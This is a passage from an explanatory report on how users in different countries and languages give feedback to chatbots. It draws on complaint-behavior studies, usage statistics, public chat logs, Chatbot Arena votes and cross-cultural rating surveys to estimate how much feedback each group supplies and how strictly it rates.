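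To separate the two, they asked 25 people who had grown up in India and now lived in the United States whether they would be as likely to return an unsatisfactory item in India. Of these, 24% would not try, 32% would be less likely to, and 16% might ask for an exchange rather than a refund. The remaining 28% would behave the same way in both countries. Several said that a shopkeeper in India was more likely to exchange an item for a customer he knew. None of the 34 people the researchers questioned in New Delhi described cash refunds as common.

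They then gave imaginary scenarios to 68 Indians living in the United States and 72 living in India. In one, the stitching of a new shirt comes undone after a couple of wearings. In another, a jacket turns out not to fit. Participants rated how likely the store was to refund their money, with higher numbers meaning more likely. The average rating for the shirt was 5.76 in the United States and 3.07 in India. For the jacket, the averages were 5.73 and 2.31. The two groups didn't differ significantly on any of the five cultural values the researchers measured.

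Blodgett and colleagues conclude that circumstances influence the decision to complain more than culture does, which is a stronger claim than their data support. The scenarios measured what people expected to get, not whether they would ask for it, and those expectations would almost certainly differ when store policies do. The 25 written answers are more relevant, but they come from a small convenience sample. People who emigrate may also differ from those who stay in ways that a questionnaire about values misses.

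*Cross-national differences in complaint behavior* compared people in China, India and Mexico with immigrants from those countries to the United States, and then with native-born Americans. It also found that store policies had a large effect on whether people sought redress, left or told others, while culture had a minor effect.

### Two groups in the same shops

Badghish and colleagues studied 254 Saudis and 129 Filipinos who all lived in Saudi Arabia, so that store policy would be the same for both groups. They asked each person to recall a bad experience with an electrical product and say what they would do if it happened again.

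| Preferred reaction | Saudis | Filipinos |
|---|---|---|
| Complain to the seller or manufacturer | 56.7% | 42.6% |
| Complain to an outside body or in public | 2.0% | 0% |
| Complain to family or friends | 27.2% | 27.9% |
| Not complain | 14.2% | 29.5% |

The Filipinos were twice as likely to keep quiet. They also scored higher on power distance and collectivism, as the cultural explanation predicts. If those values caused the silence, the Filipinos who held them most strongly should have complained least. But 29% of Filipinos in the top quarter for power distance would not complain, compared with 35% in the bottom quarter. The difference is not statistically significant, and it is the opposite of what the explanation predicts. The results for collectivism were similar, and length of stay in the country made no difference.

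The researchers think the likely cause is legal status. Filipino workers in Saudi Arabia depended on a sponsoring employer for permits that usually lasted a year, could not change jobs without the sponsor's permission and had no route to permanent residence. These conditions give workers reasons to avoid trouble that are unrelated to the values they grew up with. The researchers arrived at this explanation by ruling out others and did not test it directly. They also recruited the Saudis through a market-research panel and the Filipinos through community contacts, so part of the gap may come from who took part. Still, the study shows how nationalities can differ in identical shops even when individual values don't explain the difference.

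### Intentions and complaints made

Many of these figures describe intentions. Badghish and colleagues asked what people would do, Chelminski and Coulter asked how likely they would be to do it, and Blodgett and colleagues asked what they would expect in return. The Eurobarometer question combines people who had complained with people who only thought they would. Liu and McClure covered behavior as well as intentions. Comparing a company's count of complaints with its number of dissatisfied customers would give better evidence than any of these, because saying "I would complain" takes no effort.

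The difference matters for chatbots because between a third and three-quarters of people in each Eurobarometer country said that they complain, while the rating rates in the invented example are 2% or less. Where nearly everybody stays silent, a few habitual complainers can double a country's rate, so the ratios between countries could be much larger than in the surveys, or otherwise different.

### Rating a machine in private

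Pressing thumbs-down removes much of what makes complaining unpleasant, since there is no clerk to embarrass, no argument to lose and nobody waiting in the queue. Other customers do seem to matter in shops. *Taxonomy of the Influence of Other Customers in Consumer Complaint Behavior* sorts their influences into 17 kinds, and the factors it discusses include their mere presence. If concerns about face and harmony hold people back, differences between countries should shrink when the complaint is a private click.

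A shopper who complains may get her money back, but a user who presses thumbs-down gets nothing, so the differences in refund policy that Blodgett and colleagues describe have no obvious counterpart in these ratings. The remaining incentive is the belief that the company reads the ratings, and that belief may vary by country. A user who wants a better answer can more usefully type that the answer is wrong and ask for another, but her complaint won't appear in the log of explicit feedback unless she also presses a button.

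Luria and colleagues separated complaints in the Eurobarometer made by letter, fax or e-mail from those made in person or by telephone. The written complaints are closer to clicking a chatbot's rating buttons, although writing a letter takes far more effort and the writer expects a reply. Countries differed in written complaints, which accounted for 3% in Greece and 22% in the Netherlands. Education, age and gender predicted them significantly, but power distance and uncertainty avoidance did not.

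Rating an app takes about as little effort as giving a thumbs-down, though app ratings are public. Lim and colleagues found differences in willingness to rate apps, but these didn't divide East from West, since Japanese users resembled Australians and Canadians rather than Chinese users. In the film study by Koh and colleagues, two-thirds of the Singapore students would rate a film they liked, and 29% would rate one that disappointed them. If chatbot users were as selective, a group satisfied with 80% of its answers would produce ratings that are 90% positive.

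Badghish and colleagues advise retailers to offer online complaint systems to customers who are reluctant to complain face to face. They did not test this advice, which assumes that the reluctance comes from the face-to-face encounter. If it does, Filipino and Saudi users of a chatbot should press thumbs-down equally often for equally bad answers. If it comes from an insecure position in the country, Filipino users could also be reluctant to complain online, particularly if they suspect that someone can trace a rating to their account.

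## Which countries and languages supply chatbot feedback

Willingness to rate is only one of the factors in a group's feedback volume, which is a product:

ratings = users × messages per user × chance that the user rates the answer

Suppose two languages have equal numbers of users, but speakers of one send twice as many messages and rate twice as often:

| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
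| Users | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Messages per user in a month | 20 | 10 |
| Total messages | 20,000,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Share of answers that users rate | 0.5% | 0.25% |
| Ratings | 100,000 | 25,000 |

Language A has half of the users, two-thirds of the messages and 80% of the ratings. Its share grows at each step because the number of ratings equals the number of users times messages per user times ratings per message. A group that is 50% ahead of another on all three factors supplies 3.4 times as many ratings.

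The formula is exact only if the last factor is total ratings divided by total messages, not the average of individual people's rating rates. Suppose a country has 100 users. Ten of them send 100 messages each and rate 5% of the answers, while the other 90 send 10 messages each and never rate. Together they send 1,900 messages and leave 50 ratings, a rate of 2.6%. The average person's rate is only 0.5%, and using it in the formula would predict about 10 ratings instead of 50.

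### Users by language and country

People who mainly use a language other than English now make up over half of ChatGPT's active users (those who sent a message in the previous seven days), according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026). Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic are the most common of these languages.

The company assigns each user the language they use in the most messages. A user in Delhi who writes 40% of her messages in English, 35% in Hindi and 25% in Punjabi therefore counts as an English user. If a company sorted ratings the same way, her thumbs-down on a Hindi answer would count as English feedback.

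Since July 2023, the number of users has grown fastest in percentage terms in Africa and Asia and in countries with low scores on the Human Development Index. Among languages with at least a million active users, Uzbek, Kazakh and Burmese had the largest percentage increases in their share of users. Those shares started small, so the increases don't make Uzbek, for example, a large source of feedback.

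OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) puts the number of people who use ChatGPT at more than a billion, and OpenAI's *How India uses ChatGPT* (2026) names India as one of its largest markets by weekly users. For comparisons between countries, Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* estimates the share of the working-age population that used any generative AI product in the second half of that year:

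| Country | Share using generative AI |
|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 64.0% |
| Singapore | 60.9% |
| France | 44.0% |
| United States | 28.3% |
| Japan | 19.1% |
| Brazil | 17.1% |
| China | 16.3% |
| India | 15.7% |
| Nigeria | 9.3% |
| Russia | 8.0% |

A country's share of the world's users also depends on its population. India has over four times as many working-age people as the United States, so on these figures it has at least twice as many AI users, although Americans are more likely to use AI. The United Arab Emirates ranks first but has too few people to supply many ratings.

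Microsoft derives its estimates from data its own products collect and adjusts them for each country's devices, internet access and population. Some estimates are coarse. Twelve West African countries, from Benin to Togo, have the same figures as one another in both halves of 2025, which suggests that they share a single regional estimate.

The estimates also cover all AI products together, but each company has a different mix of users across countries. DeepSeek, a free Chinese chatbot, spread fastest in China, Russia, Iran, Cuba, Belarus and much of Africa, and has few users in North America and Europe. A dataset of DeepSeek ratings would therefore have a very different mix of countries from a dataset of ChatGPT ratings.

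How well a chatbot works in a language can affect how many people use it. South Korea's share rose from 25.9% to 30.7% within 2025, the largest increase in Microsoft's table. Microsoft attributes this partly to the models' improvement in Korean. On the Korean university entrance exam, GPT-3.5 scored 16, GPT-4o scored 75 and GPT-5 scored 100. The same year also brought government programs and a craze for AI-generated pictures in the style of a Japanese animation studio, so the effect of language quality alone is unclear. If that effect is large, a chatbot that writes badly in a language will attract few of its speakers and collect few of the ratings that could help improve the chatbot.

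### Messages per user

OpenAI ranks countries by messages sent per inhabitant. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) lists the ten countries that had climbed furthest in this ranking, including Austria (11th), Japan (35th), Brazil (42nd), Mexico (54th) and Tanzania (96th). Peru, Uruguay and Costa Rica rose the most in the following quarter.

Messages per inhabitant combine the first two factors of the formula. If 10% of a country's people use ChatGPT and each user sends 50 messages a month, the country sends 5 messages per inhabitant per month. A country where 50% use it and each user sends 10 also sends 5. Multiplying this figure by the population gives the total number of messages, so an estimate of feedback volume doesn't need the two factors separately.

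A ranking of countries by messages per person isn't enough to estimate each country's total. Brazil has about 23 times as many inhabitants as Austria, so Austria would have to send about 23 times as many messages per person to match Brazil's total. The ranking shows that Austria sends more messages per person, but not whether it sends 1.5 times as many or 10 times as many.

People also write more to ChatGPT the longer they have used it. In a 0.1% sample of accounts created between October 2025 and May 2026, OpenAI found that users sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start. Countries where most users are new would then send fewer messages per user, so the countries of Africa and Asia where ChatGPT use is growing fast may have a smaller share of messages than of users, at least for now.

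Creo's *An bhfuil Gaeilge agat?* (Irish for "Do you speak Irish?") combined two public chat logs, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, and compared conversation length across 28 languages of European origin. The average conversation in these logs had 3.7 messages in English, 4.6 in Spanish, 4.8 in Portuguese and 5.7 in Ukrainian, counting messages from both the user and the chatbot. A longer conversation contains more answers that a user could rate. Portuguese speakers may not send more messages overall than English speakers, however, because they may start fewer conversations.

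### What the usage figures leave out

OpenAI's current country ranking, published in *Signals individual data* (2026), covers only the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans, which people generally manage for themselves. It excludes business accounts and Codex, the company's programming tool, and OpenAI acknowledges that business and technical use is probably higher than the figures suggest. If companies in rich countries buy more business plans, the ranking understates how many messages come from those countries. Ratings from business accounts matter here only if OpenAI pools them with the rest.

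The ranking also omits countries with too little data and countries where OpenAI doesn't operate. Users in countries where it doesn't operate may still supply some feedback by getting around the restrictions, and the company may log their ratings under another country.

OpenAI (2026) says its published statistics exclude users who say they are under 18 and users who have opted out of having their data used for training. The company also adds random noise to protect privacy and withholds results for small groups. Excluding users who opted out may make the figures more relevant to pooled feedback, if opting out also keeps their ratings out of training. Withholding results for small groups is a greater drawback, because pooling is most likely to outweigh those groups' ratings.

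A country's chatbot users can also differ from its general population. In India, users who report being 18 to 24 send just under half of the messages, compared with about a third worldwide, and a little under 60% of users have typically masculine names. In the European complaint data that Luria and colleagues analyzed, older people complained less than younger ones. If chatbot ratings in India follow the same pattern, the country's young users would supply more ratings per message than an older population would.

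### How often users rate an answer

*Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) provides one of the few recent measurements of how often users rate answers. It studied a coding assistant used by Google's own developers, with a random sample of 372 developers who had each made more than ten requests over nine weeks in 2025. They sent about 36,000 messages in 6,300 conversations and rated about 200 of the answers (0.6%), an average of about one rating for every two developers. The ratings fell in about 120 conversations (2%).

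The formula requires the 0.6% figure because it is based on messages. Multiplying the number of messages by 2% instead would overestimate the number of ratings more than threefold.

Nam and colleagues attribute the low rate to developers' lack of motivation to interrupt their work. The same developers often showed their opinion in their next message, for example by thanking the assistant or telling it to fix an error. Automated analysis found a positive or negative tone in about 8% of messages, more than 13 times the rate of thumbs, and a company that counts only explicit feedback misses nearly all of this.

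Visitors to BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta opened to the public in 2022, rated answers far more often. According to figures in *BlenderBot 3* (2022), they rated 7.0% of the larger version's answers (4.0% thumbs-up and 3.0% thumbs-down) and 6.6% of the smaller version's. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) describes a later and larger set of BlenderBot conversations, in which the rate was 4.8%. In that set, 19% of conversations contained at least one rating, and 31% of users gave at least one.

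The BlenderBot rates are roughly ten times Google's, perhaps partly because BlenderBot's visitors were trying out a new chatbot while Google's developers were trying to finish code. This gap is much larger than the twofold difference between Swedes and Belgians in the share who say they complain. One product's rate is therefore a poor guide to another's, and two countries' rates could differ simply because people there use the chatbot for different things.

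The company also influences how often users give feedback by prompting them for it, as app developers do when they ask for star ratings. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) noted in *Constraining Participation* that ChatGPT sometimes asked users to choose between two answers.

None of the log studies reports a rate by country or language, and no chatbot company appears to have published one. The Google study doesn't report where its developers live or which languages they write in, and programmers at one company wouldn't represent a country's chatbot users anyway.

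### A survey of raters by region

Cooper and Zafiroglu come closest to a regional comparison. In May 2023 they surveyed 526 ChatGPT users, and 76% said they had used the thumbs-up or thumbs-down buttons. That share is weak evidence about users in general, because the researchers wanted to study people who had given feedback and asked about it when screening part of the sample.

The survey is more useful for comparing regions. The researchers measured associations with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no relation to 1 for a complete one. The value was 0.04 for region and use of the thumbs, well within what chance would produce, and 0.19 for region and written feedback, which was statistically significant. Where people lived thus seemed to matter for whether they wrote comments but not for whether they used the thumbs. This fits the previous section's idea that differences between countries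 shrink when feedback takes little effort.

The sample is too narrow to settle which countries and languages supply chatbot feedback. Europeans outside the United Kingdom made up 55% of those who gave a region, and only nine respondents lived in Asia. The researchers had to merge the smaller regions to analyze responses by region. Respondents recruited through a paid survey site had to be fluent in English, so people who use ChatGPT only in another language were mostly absent. Language was one of the most common obstacles respondents reported to using ChatGPT or giving feedback.

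The survey also asked whether people had ever used the thumbs, not how many answers they rated, so two regions with equal shares of people who had used them could still supply very different amounts of feedback. People's estimates of how often they rate are doubtful too. Of those who had used the thumbs, 53% said they did so at least half of the times they used ChatGPT, which is hard to reconcile with logs showing ratings on 0.6% to 7% of answers.

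Daily users of ChatGPT were more likely than others to have used the thumbs-up or thumbs-down buttons. This may mean that heavy users rate a larger share of the answers they receive, as in the invented country of 100 people, or only that they had more chances to press a button at least once. If they do rate a larger share, a group with more heavy users supplies more feedback both because it sends more messages and because it rates more of the answers.

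### The languages in public chat logs

Researchers who lack company data often use public collections of conversations. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) built *WildChat* by offering free access to ChatGPT and GPT-4 to anyone who agreed to have their conversations released. They gathered about a million conversations between April 2023 and May 2024. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) contains another million, collected from April to August 2023 on a free website where visitors could talk to one model or compare two.

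Zhao and colleagues compared the languages of several chatbot datasets, including ShareGPT and Open Assistant. They counted by turn, meaning one user message and the chatbot's reply. ShareGPT consists of ChatGPT conversations that users chose to share, while contributors wrote the Open Assistant conversations as training material.

| Collection | English | Chinese | Russian | Spanish | French | German | Other |
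|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 52.9% | 13.4% | 11.6% | 2.7% | 3.4% | 1.3% | 14.7% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 78.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% | 2.4% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 11.3% |
| ShareGPT | 92.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 1.9% | 0.3% | 4.9% |
| Open Assistant | 56.0% | 4.1% | 10.3% | 17.6% | 3.3% | 3.9% | 4.9% |

A newer collection, *ShareChat* (2025), draws on five chatbot platforms. English accounts for 61.8% of its conversations and Japanese for 18.0%, and no other language reaches 3%.

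English is the most common language in every collection. The second most common is Chinese in WildChat, Japanese in ShareChat and, according to Zheng and colleagues, Portuguese in LMSYS-Chat-1M. OpenAI lists Spanish second among ChatGPT's own users, but Spanish accounts for under 3% of the turns in WildChat. Using WildChat to represent ChatGPT's feedback would therefore give far too much weight to Chinese and Russian speakers and far too little to Spanish speakers.

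How WildChat recruited users probably explains much of this. It offered free access without an account, which would appeal most to people who couldn't easily get ChatGPT otherwise. Users with internet addresses in Russia, mainland China and Hong Kong made up 30% of the total. Microsoft estimates that only 8% of working-age Russians use AI, and says American services face restrictions in Russia and China. WildChat thus has many users from countries that OpenAI's figures leave out or barely cover. *Linguistic Landscape of Generative AI Perception* (2024) also cautions that WildChat may not reflect real use across languages, because its users agreed to data collection in exchange for free access.

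LMSYS-Chat-1M has a different bias. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, note that its users came to evaluate models, while WildChat's users were closer to doing daily tasks. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) likewise describes LMSYS-Chat-1M conversations as test sessions, in which people tend to open with hostile or explicit prompts. An English speaker who tests six models with the same trick question adds six English conversations to the log.

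The English share also depends on whether turns or conversations are counted. English accounts for 53% of WildChat's turns, but *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) reports that 478,498 of 1,039,785 conversations, or 46%, are in English. English conversations must have more turns on average than the rest, unless the two counts identified languages differently. Since users rate individual answers, the share of turns is the better guide to potential feedback.

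A few sources that submit many conversations can distort these logs further. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) used a later version of WildChat and removed 677,000 conversations that came from only 3,099 internet addresses, an average of more than 200 each. It also dropped everything from September 2024 on, because daily traffic showed huge spikes that didn't look like ordinary conversation. Zheng and colleagues found clusters of near-identical prompts in LMSYS-Chat-1M that scripts may have submitted. If one such script writes in Russian, it can raise Russian's apparent share of the log.

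Neither log includes ratings. Chatbot Arena, the comparison site that supplied part of LMSYS-Chat-1M, has separately released votes on pairs of answers, but the voters came to the site to compare models. Their votes can show which languages the site's visitors use, but not how often an ordinary user in Mexico presses thumbs-down.

### English speakers' share of use and of ratings

English speakers dominate the public chatbot logs. They no longer dominate ChatGPT's user base, though English is probably still its largest single language, and they may still send most of the messages if they write more than other users. There is no direct evidence on whether English speakers also dominate the ratings.

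The gap between the two claims can be large. Suppose that English speakers are 45% of a chatbot's users, which is consistent with OpenAI's "over half" for everyone else. Their share of the ratings then depends on how many ratings each of them gives compared with other users, through writing more, rating more often or both:

| Ratings per English-speaking user, relative to other users | English share of all ratings |
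|---|---|
| One-third as many | 21% |
| Half as many | 29% |
| Equal | 45% |
| Twice as many | 62% |
| Three times as many | 71% |

English speakers would supply most of the ratings if each gave 22% more than the average speaker of another language. If each gave half as many, they would supply 29%, which could still be more than speakers of any other single language, because dozens of languages share the rest. The gaps between countries in complaint surveys are large enough to make a twofold difference in either direction plausible, so usage figures alone don't show whether English speakers supply under a third of the ratings or nearly two-thirds.

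A country's share of chatbot feedback may not reflect its share of users, because people in some countries may rate more readily than in others. If Americans rate more readily than Indians, the United States could supply more feedback than India despite having fewer AI users, and the opposite is equally possible. Outsiders also can't tell whether a small language is missing from the feedback because few people use the chatbot in it or because its speakers don't rate the answers. Better answers in the language might bring in more users in the first case, while a more visible button or a prompt might persuade existing users to rate in the second.

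A company could calculate the rating rate for each country and language by dividing ratings by answers in its existing logs. OpenAI publishes a ranking of countries by messages per inhabitant, with noise and minimum group sizes to protect privacy, and it could publish rating rates with the same protections. Actual rates would be more useful than ranks, since ranks can't be used in the formula.

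## How people in different countries and languages judge AI answers

A gap between groups' ratings can come from different tastes or from one group rating more strictly, and even a complete count of ratings by country would not show which one caused it. The difference matters for pooled feedback because groups that differ only in strictness still agree on which answers are better.

### Separating taste from strictness

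Researchers could separate the two causes by showing several groups the same prompts and answers and asking each person which answer is better and whether each one is good enough. Suppose people in three countries read a blunt letter and a courteous letter to a landlord. The results are invented:

| | Prefer the courteous letter | Blunt letter is good enough | Courteous letter is good enough |
|---|---|---|---|
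| Country A | 50% | 70% | 70% |
| Country B | 50% | 40% | 40% |
| Country C | 80% | 40% | 75% |

People in countries A and B are evenly split on which letter they prefer, but people in B approve of both letters less often, as they would if their threshold for approval were higher. People in C prefer the more courteous letter. A company that collected only thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings of the blunt letter would see 40% approval in both B and C, and could not tell whether the low approval came from stricter rating or a preference for the other letter.

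The method works only if the answers vary enough. If both letters fill a page and people in B want three sentences, they will reject both but choose each about equally often when comparing them, so their preference for short letters will look like strictness. The answers must also mean the same thing in every language. No published study of chatbot answers appears to meet all these conditions, but several meet some of them.

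### Votes on Chatbot Arena

On Chatbot Arena, visitors read answers from two anonymous models and vote that A is better, B is better, the answers tie, or both are bad. "Both are bad" is an absolute rating, and the other options are comparisons. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analyzed 1,260,967 of these votes from May 2023 to August 2024. They included only models with fixed versions to find out whether people's standards rise even when the models stay the same.

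In their model of a vote, each answer has a quality as the voter perceives it, and the voter has a threshold that an answer must reach:

- If the better answer is below the threshold, the vote is "both are bad".
- Otherwise, a voter who picks a winner picks the better answer.

Suppose a voter thinks that two answers deserve 6 and 4 out of 10. She votes for the first if her threshold for a good answer is 5, but if it is 7, she votes that both are bad, and her preference for the first is not recorded. "Both are bad" votes can become more common because thresholds rise, voters look more closely and notice more flaws, or the answers get worse.

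Chen and colleagues found that the share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair of models rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The share averaged 17.1% over the whole period. It rose in all 14 pairs that had enough votes in both 2023 and 2024, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. The same voters also grew harsher over time, and people who joined later were harsher from their first vote. The trend remained after controlling for the difficulty and subject of the prompts and for changes to the website.

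Among votes that picked a winner, the model with the better overall record won about two-thirds of the time. That share fell during 2023, when there were far fewer votes. From January to August 2024 it did not change (margin of error about ±2 points), while "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points. Raters' standards can therefore change a lot while their preferences between models stay much the same.

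Comparisons still depend somewhat on each group's threshold for an acceptable answer, however, when raters can reject both answers. Suppose a lenient group picks a winner in 100 votes. The stronger model wins 10 of the 20 votes in which both answers are weak and 56 of the other 80, for a total of 66%. A strict group with identical preferences would reject both answers in the 20 weak cases, so the stronger model would win 56 of its 80 votes, or 70%. The groups would seem to differ slightly in taste. Chen and colleagues propose always asking for both a forced choice and a separate judgment of acceptability, which would avoid this problem.

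### Votes by language

Chen and colleagues also report the votes by the language of the prompt. In every named language with at least 20,000 votes, "both are bad" became more common over time:

| Prompt language | Share of all votes | "Both are bad" | Monthly rise for the same pair of models (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 57% | 17.2% | 1.53 |
| Chinese | 11% | 18.6% | 2.38 |
| Russian | 9% | 19.0% | 1.78 |
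| German | 3% | 16.4% | 1.59 |
| Korean | 2% | 15.8% | 3.75 |
| Japanese | 2% | 16.0% | 1.52 |
| Spanish | 2% | 15.4% | 1.74 |

Russian speakers seem the strictest and Spanish speakers the most lenient, but the percentages of "both are bad" votes are raw averages over different prompts, models and voters. Each of these can produce a gap as large as the 3.6 points between Russian and Spanish, or nearly so:

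- "Both are bad" made up 14.7% of votes on easy English prompts with a single question, against 17.2% for English prompts in general.
- The share was 20.4% for the weakest third of model pairs and 14.5% for the strongest third. The website chooses the models, but its selection changed over time, so languages whose speakers voted in different months saw different models.
- Within the same month, people who had already voted at least ten times were 2.6 points more likely to reject both answers. A language with many regular visitors would look stricter.

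The comparison also depends on when people voted. Over the whole period, voters who wrote in Korean rejected both answers at a rate 1.4 points lower than those who wrote in English. But their rate was rising 2.2 points a month faster, enough to close that gap in under a month if the votes in both languages were otherwise alike. A ranking of languages by strictness might therefore change from one season to the next.

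A gap between languages may also reflect worse answers in one of them, which would be hard to correct for. Chen and colleagues cut the average rise in models' results over time from 1.40 points a month to 0.19 by subtracting from each model's results the rise measured on pairs without that model. If every model writes worse Russian than English, a similar subtraction between languages would wrongly count that difference in quality as stricter rating and remove it.

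Chen and colleagues report the steady ranking only for all votes combined, so Russian and Spanish speakers could still prefer different models. The published figures also don't show whether speakers of some languages prefer longer answers, although the log includes the length of every answer.

### Hedged verdicts from paid raters

A gap between languages can also appear in graded comparisons. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of about 40,000 comparisons that more than 6,400 paid raters in 77 countries and regions made for the chip company Nvidia. About a fifth of the comparisons were in 13 languages other than English. Raters could say that one answer was slightly better, better or much better than the other.

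On general, scientific and programming tasks, the most common combined rating was that one answer was "better", while ratings on the multilingual tasks clustered around a tie. A middle response style among raters in other languages could explain this, but ratings in an earlier Nvidia dataset, entirely in English, also clustered around a tie, so the pattern doesn't require a cultural explanation. A different contractor managed the multilingual raters and may have trained them to judge more cautiously. Wang and colleagues also suspect that the multilingual prompts were easier, which would make the two answers more alike.

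Raters' strictness can also determine which comparisons a developer keeps. Each pair of answers in the Nvidia dataset had three to five raters, and the team dropped the pair if even one of them said that neither answer was valid. Suppose each of three raters independently says this 5% of the time in one group and 10% of the time in another. The first group would lose 14% of its pairs and the second 27%. Real raters would often object to the same bad answers, which would narrow the gap, but a strict group could still end up with fewer comparisons in the training data even if it had the same tastes as everyone else.

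### Directness and politeness

A few small studies directly measure taste. For *Culturally-Aware Conversations* (2025), Havaldar, Rai and colleagues wrote 48 short conversations with the help of a language model. Each ended with five versions of the same reply that differed only in style. In one conversation, a friend explains how failing an exam changed his study habits, and the versions range from proud to humble. The researchers asked 24 people from eight countries to choose the most appropriate version by the norms they were used to.

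The choices broadly matched earlier research on national communication styles. Dutch participants favored directness, and Japanese participants favored politeness. Americans chose more self-revealing replies than people from any other country, especially at work and among acquaintances. Nigerians favored insistence when offering food or gifts.

These results come from three people per country, so one unusual participant could change a country's result. Everyone read the conversations in English. The conversations were between people, such as a boss and an employee or two neighbors, and people may want a different tone from a chatbot. Preferences also varied with the relationship within a country. Indian participants preferred more expressions of gratitude at work than within the family, where they treated help as a duty. The tone an Indian user prefers may therefore depend on whether she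 thinks of the chatbot as a colleague or as something closer to family.

### Standards for bad behavior and AI judges

People in different countries may also disagree about whether an answer is biased or harmful. In *CuBEs*, Ayad, Mitra and Mukherji (2026) asked 60 people, five in each of 12 countries, to judge short dialogues in which an AI system might be doing something wrong. In one, a Filipino user who believes in *usog*, a folk explanation of illness, asks for help keeping a log of a visit alongside medical symptoms. The AI rejects the folk explanation but helps with the log. Participants said whether the AI was reinforcing a delusion, partly doing so or not doing so.

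The dialogues included 11 questions of this kind, and the majority answer was the same in all 12 countries for only one. Majorities in Pakistan, the Philippines and Nigeria were stricter than those elsewhere in judging whether an answer contained a hidden stereotype. Participants in every country were fairly lenient about answers that reinforced delusions. Strict and lenient countries did not cluster by region.

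Ayad and colleagues adapted the dialogues to each country, so Pakistanis and Germans did not judge the same ones. A majority in Pakistan might have called a dialogue a stereotype because the Pakistani version contained a more obvious one. Agreement within countries was also low, averaging 0.28 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. It ranged from 0.54 in Nigeria to 0.10 in France, where five other people could easily have produced a different majority.

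Ayad and colleagues also had four language models judge the same dialogues. Developers increasingly use such models in place of human judges, and their verdicts can serve as a reward signal. The model the researchers chose for their later tests matched the human majority 68% of the time. All four models tended toward the same typical verdict for every country, so their verdicts varied less between countries than the human majorities did. In a related test, Havaldar and colleagues asked five models to pick the reply that people in a given country would find appropriate. The models did best for the United States and the Netherlands (64% correct) and worst for India (49%).

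An AI judge could therefore hide real differences between countries even if a company collected enough human ratings to reveal them. However, low agreement among human raters limits how closely any judge could match them. Ayad and colleagues found that the models matched the majority best in countries where people agreed most, so some of the models' apparent errors may come from unreliable majorities.

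### From PRISM to Community Alignment

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) describes an earlier and much larger collection of ratings, which 1,500 people from 75 countries gave in 8,011 live conversations with 21 language models, mostly about values and controversial subjects. Each rating is linked to a profile of the rater, so researchers can correct for how an individual uses the scale. But participants almost always wrote in English, and they chose their own prompts, so differences in ratings between countries may partly reflect differences in what people asked.

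For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) surveyed 15,000 adults, 3,000 each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The samples were nationally representative by age, gender, education and region. Each participant saw 20 of 60 everyday requests, such as ideas for a toast or advice on talking to one's mother. Professional translators put the prompts and answers into French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi, and half of the Indian participants read them in English.

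For each prompt, participants chose the best of four short answers. One was a language model's ordinary answer. The researchers had selected the others to differ in values, with one at each end of a dimension and one in between. Most of the prompts used two dimensions from research on the World Values Survey:

- Traditional values stress religion, family and respect for authority, while secular-rational values stress reason and individual choice.
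- Survival values stress economic and physical security, while self-expression values stress tolerance, equality and a say in decisions.

Each participant got a score on each dimension. The score on the first was the average of the participant's choices, with a secular choice counted as 1, a balanced one as 0.5 and a traditional one as 0. Choices of the ordinary answer were left out. Since participants only chose between answers, a strict threshold could not affect the results.

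Scores were distributed very similarly in all five countries, with most people near the middle and many toward each end. The two dimensions explained large differences between countries in the World Values Survey, but not in people's choices between chatbot answers. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because the survey covers subjects such as God and abortion, while their prompts were ordinary and nonpolitical.

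The evidence that countries have similar tastes is stronger than the evidence that tastes vary within them. If the two dimensions were equally common, each of a participant's scores rests on about seven choices, or fewer if she sometimes picked the ordinary answer. Someone who picked at random among the other three answers seven times would have about a one in four chance of scoring below 0.3 or above 0.7. Some of the apparent variety in taste must therefore be noise. Averaging 3,000 people cancels out this noise, so a large difference between national averages would have been visible.

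Zhang and colleagues chose the dimensions partly because individuals had disagreed most about them in a smaller study. They did not test whether people in different countries prefer different lengths or levels of formality, and all the answers were two or three sentences long. Participants judged answers to someone else's request, which may matter less to them than answers to their own.

### Answers that were too alike

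The survey used specially selected answers because models' usual answers seldom differ in values. Zhang and colleagues gave the same prompts to 21 models and had another model, GPT-4o, classify the answers. In English, nearly all the models wrote answers that were secular and favored self-expression. On average, only 15% of sets of four answers from the same model contained one with traditional values, and 30% contained one with survival values.

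Suppose a user writes that she is struggling with a loss, and she wants an answer that mentions her faith. If the company shows her only secular answers, her choice shows which of them she prefers, and the data don't record that she wanted a religious one. She might rate every answer poorly, but so would a strict user who wanted a secular answer.

Datasets of comparisons can make groups look more alike than they are when the answers being compared reflect the same values. PRISM had this problem even though its answers came from 21 models, because the models shared the same default values. Comparisons of ordinary answers can still show what people prefer in qualities that do vary, such as length or accuracy.

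Zhang and colleagues got more varied answers by asking one model to write a set of four at once that represented diverse values, without saying which values. The share of sets that included a traditional answer rose to 60%, and the share that included a survival-oriented answer rose to 53%.

They then tested whether the variety affected what a model could learn. They tried to train models on the PRISM prompts to favor each end of the two dimensions, and measured how often the trained model's answers fit the chosen value better than the original model's did. Models trained on the original PRISM answers, or on ordinary answers from one model, won about half of the comparisons, as expected by chance. Models trained on the more varied answers won about 70% to 90%.

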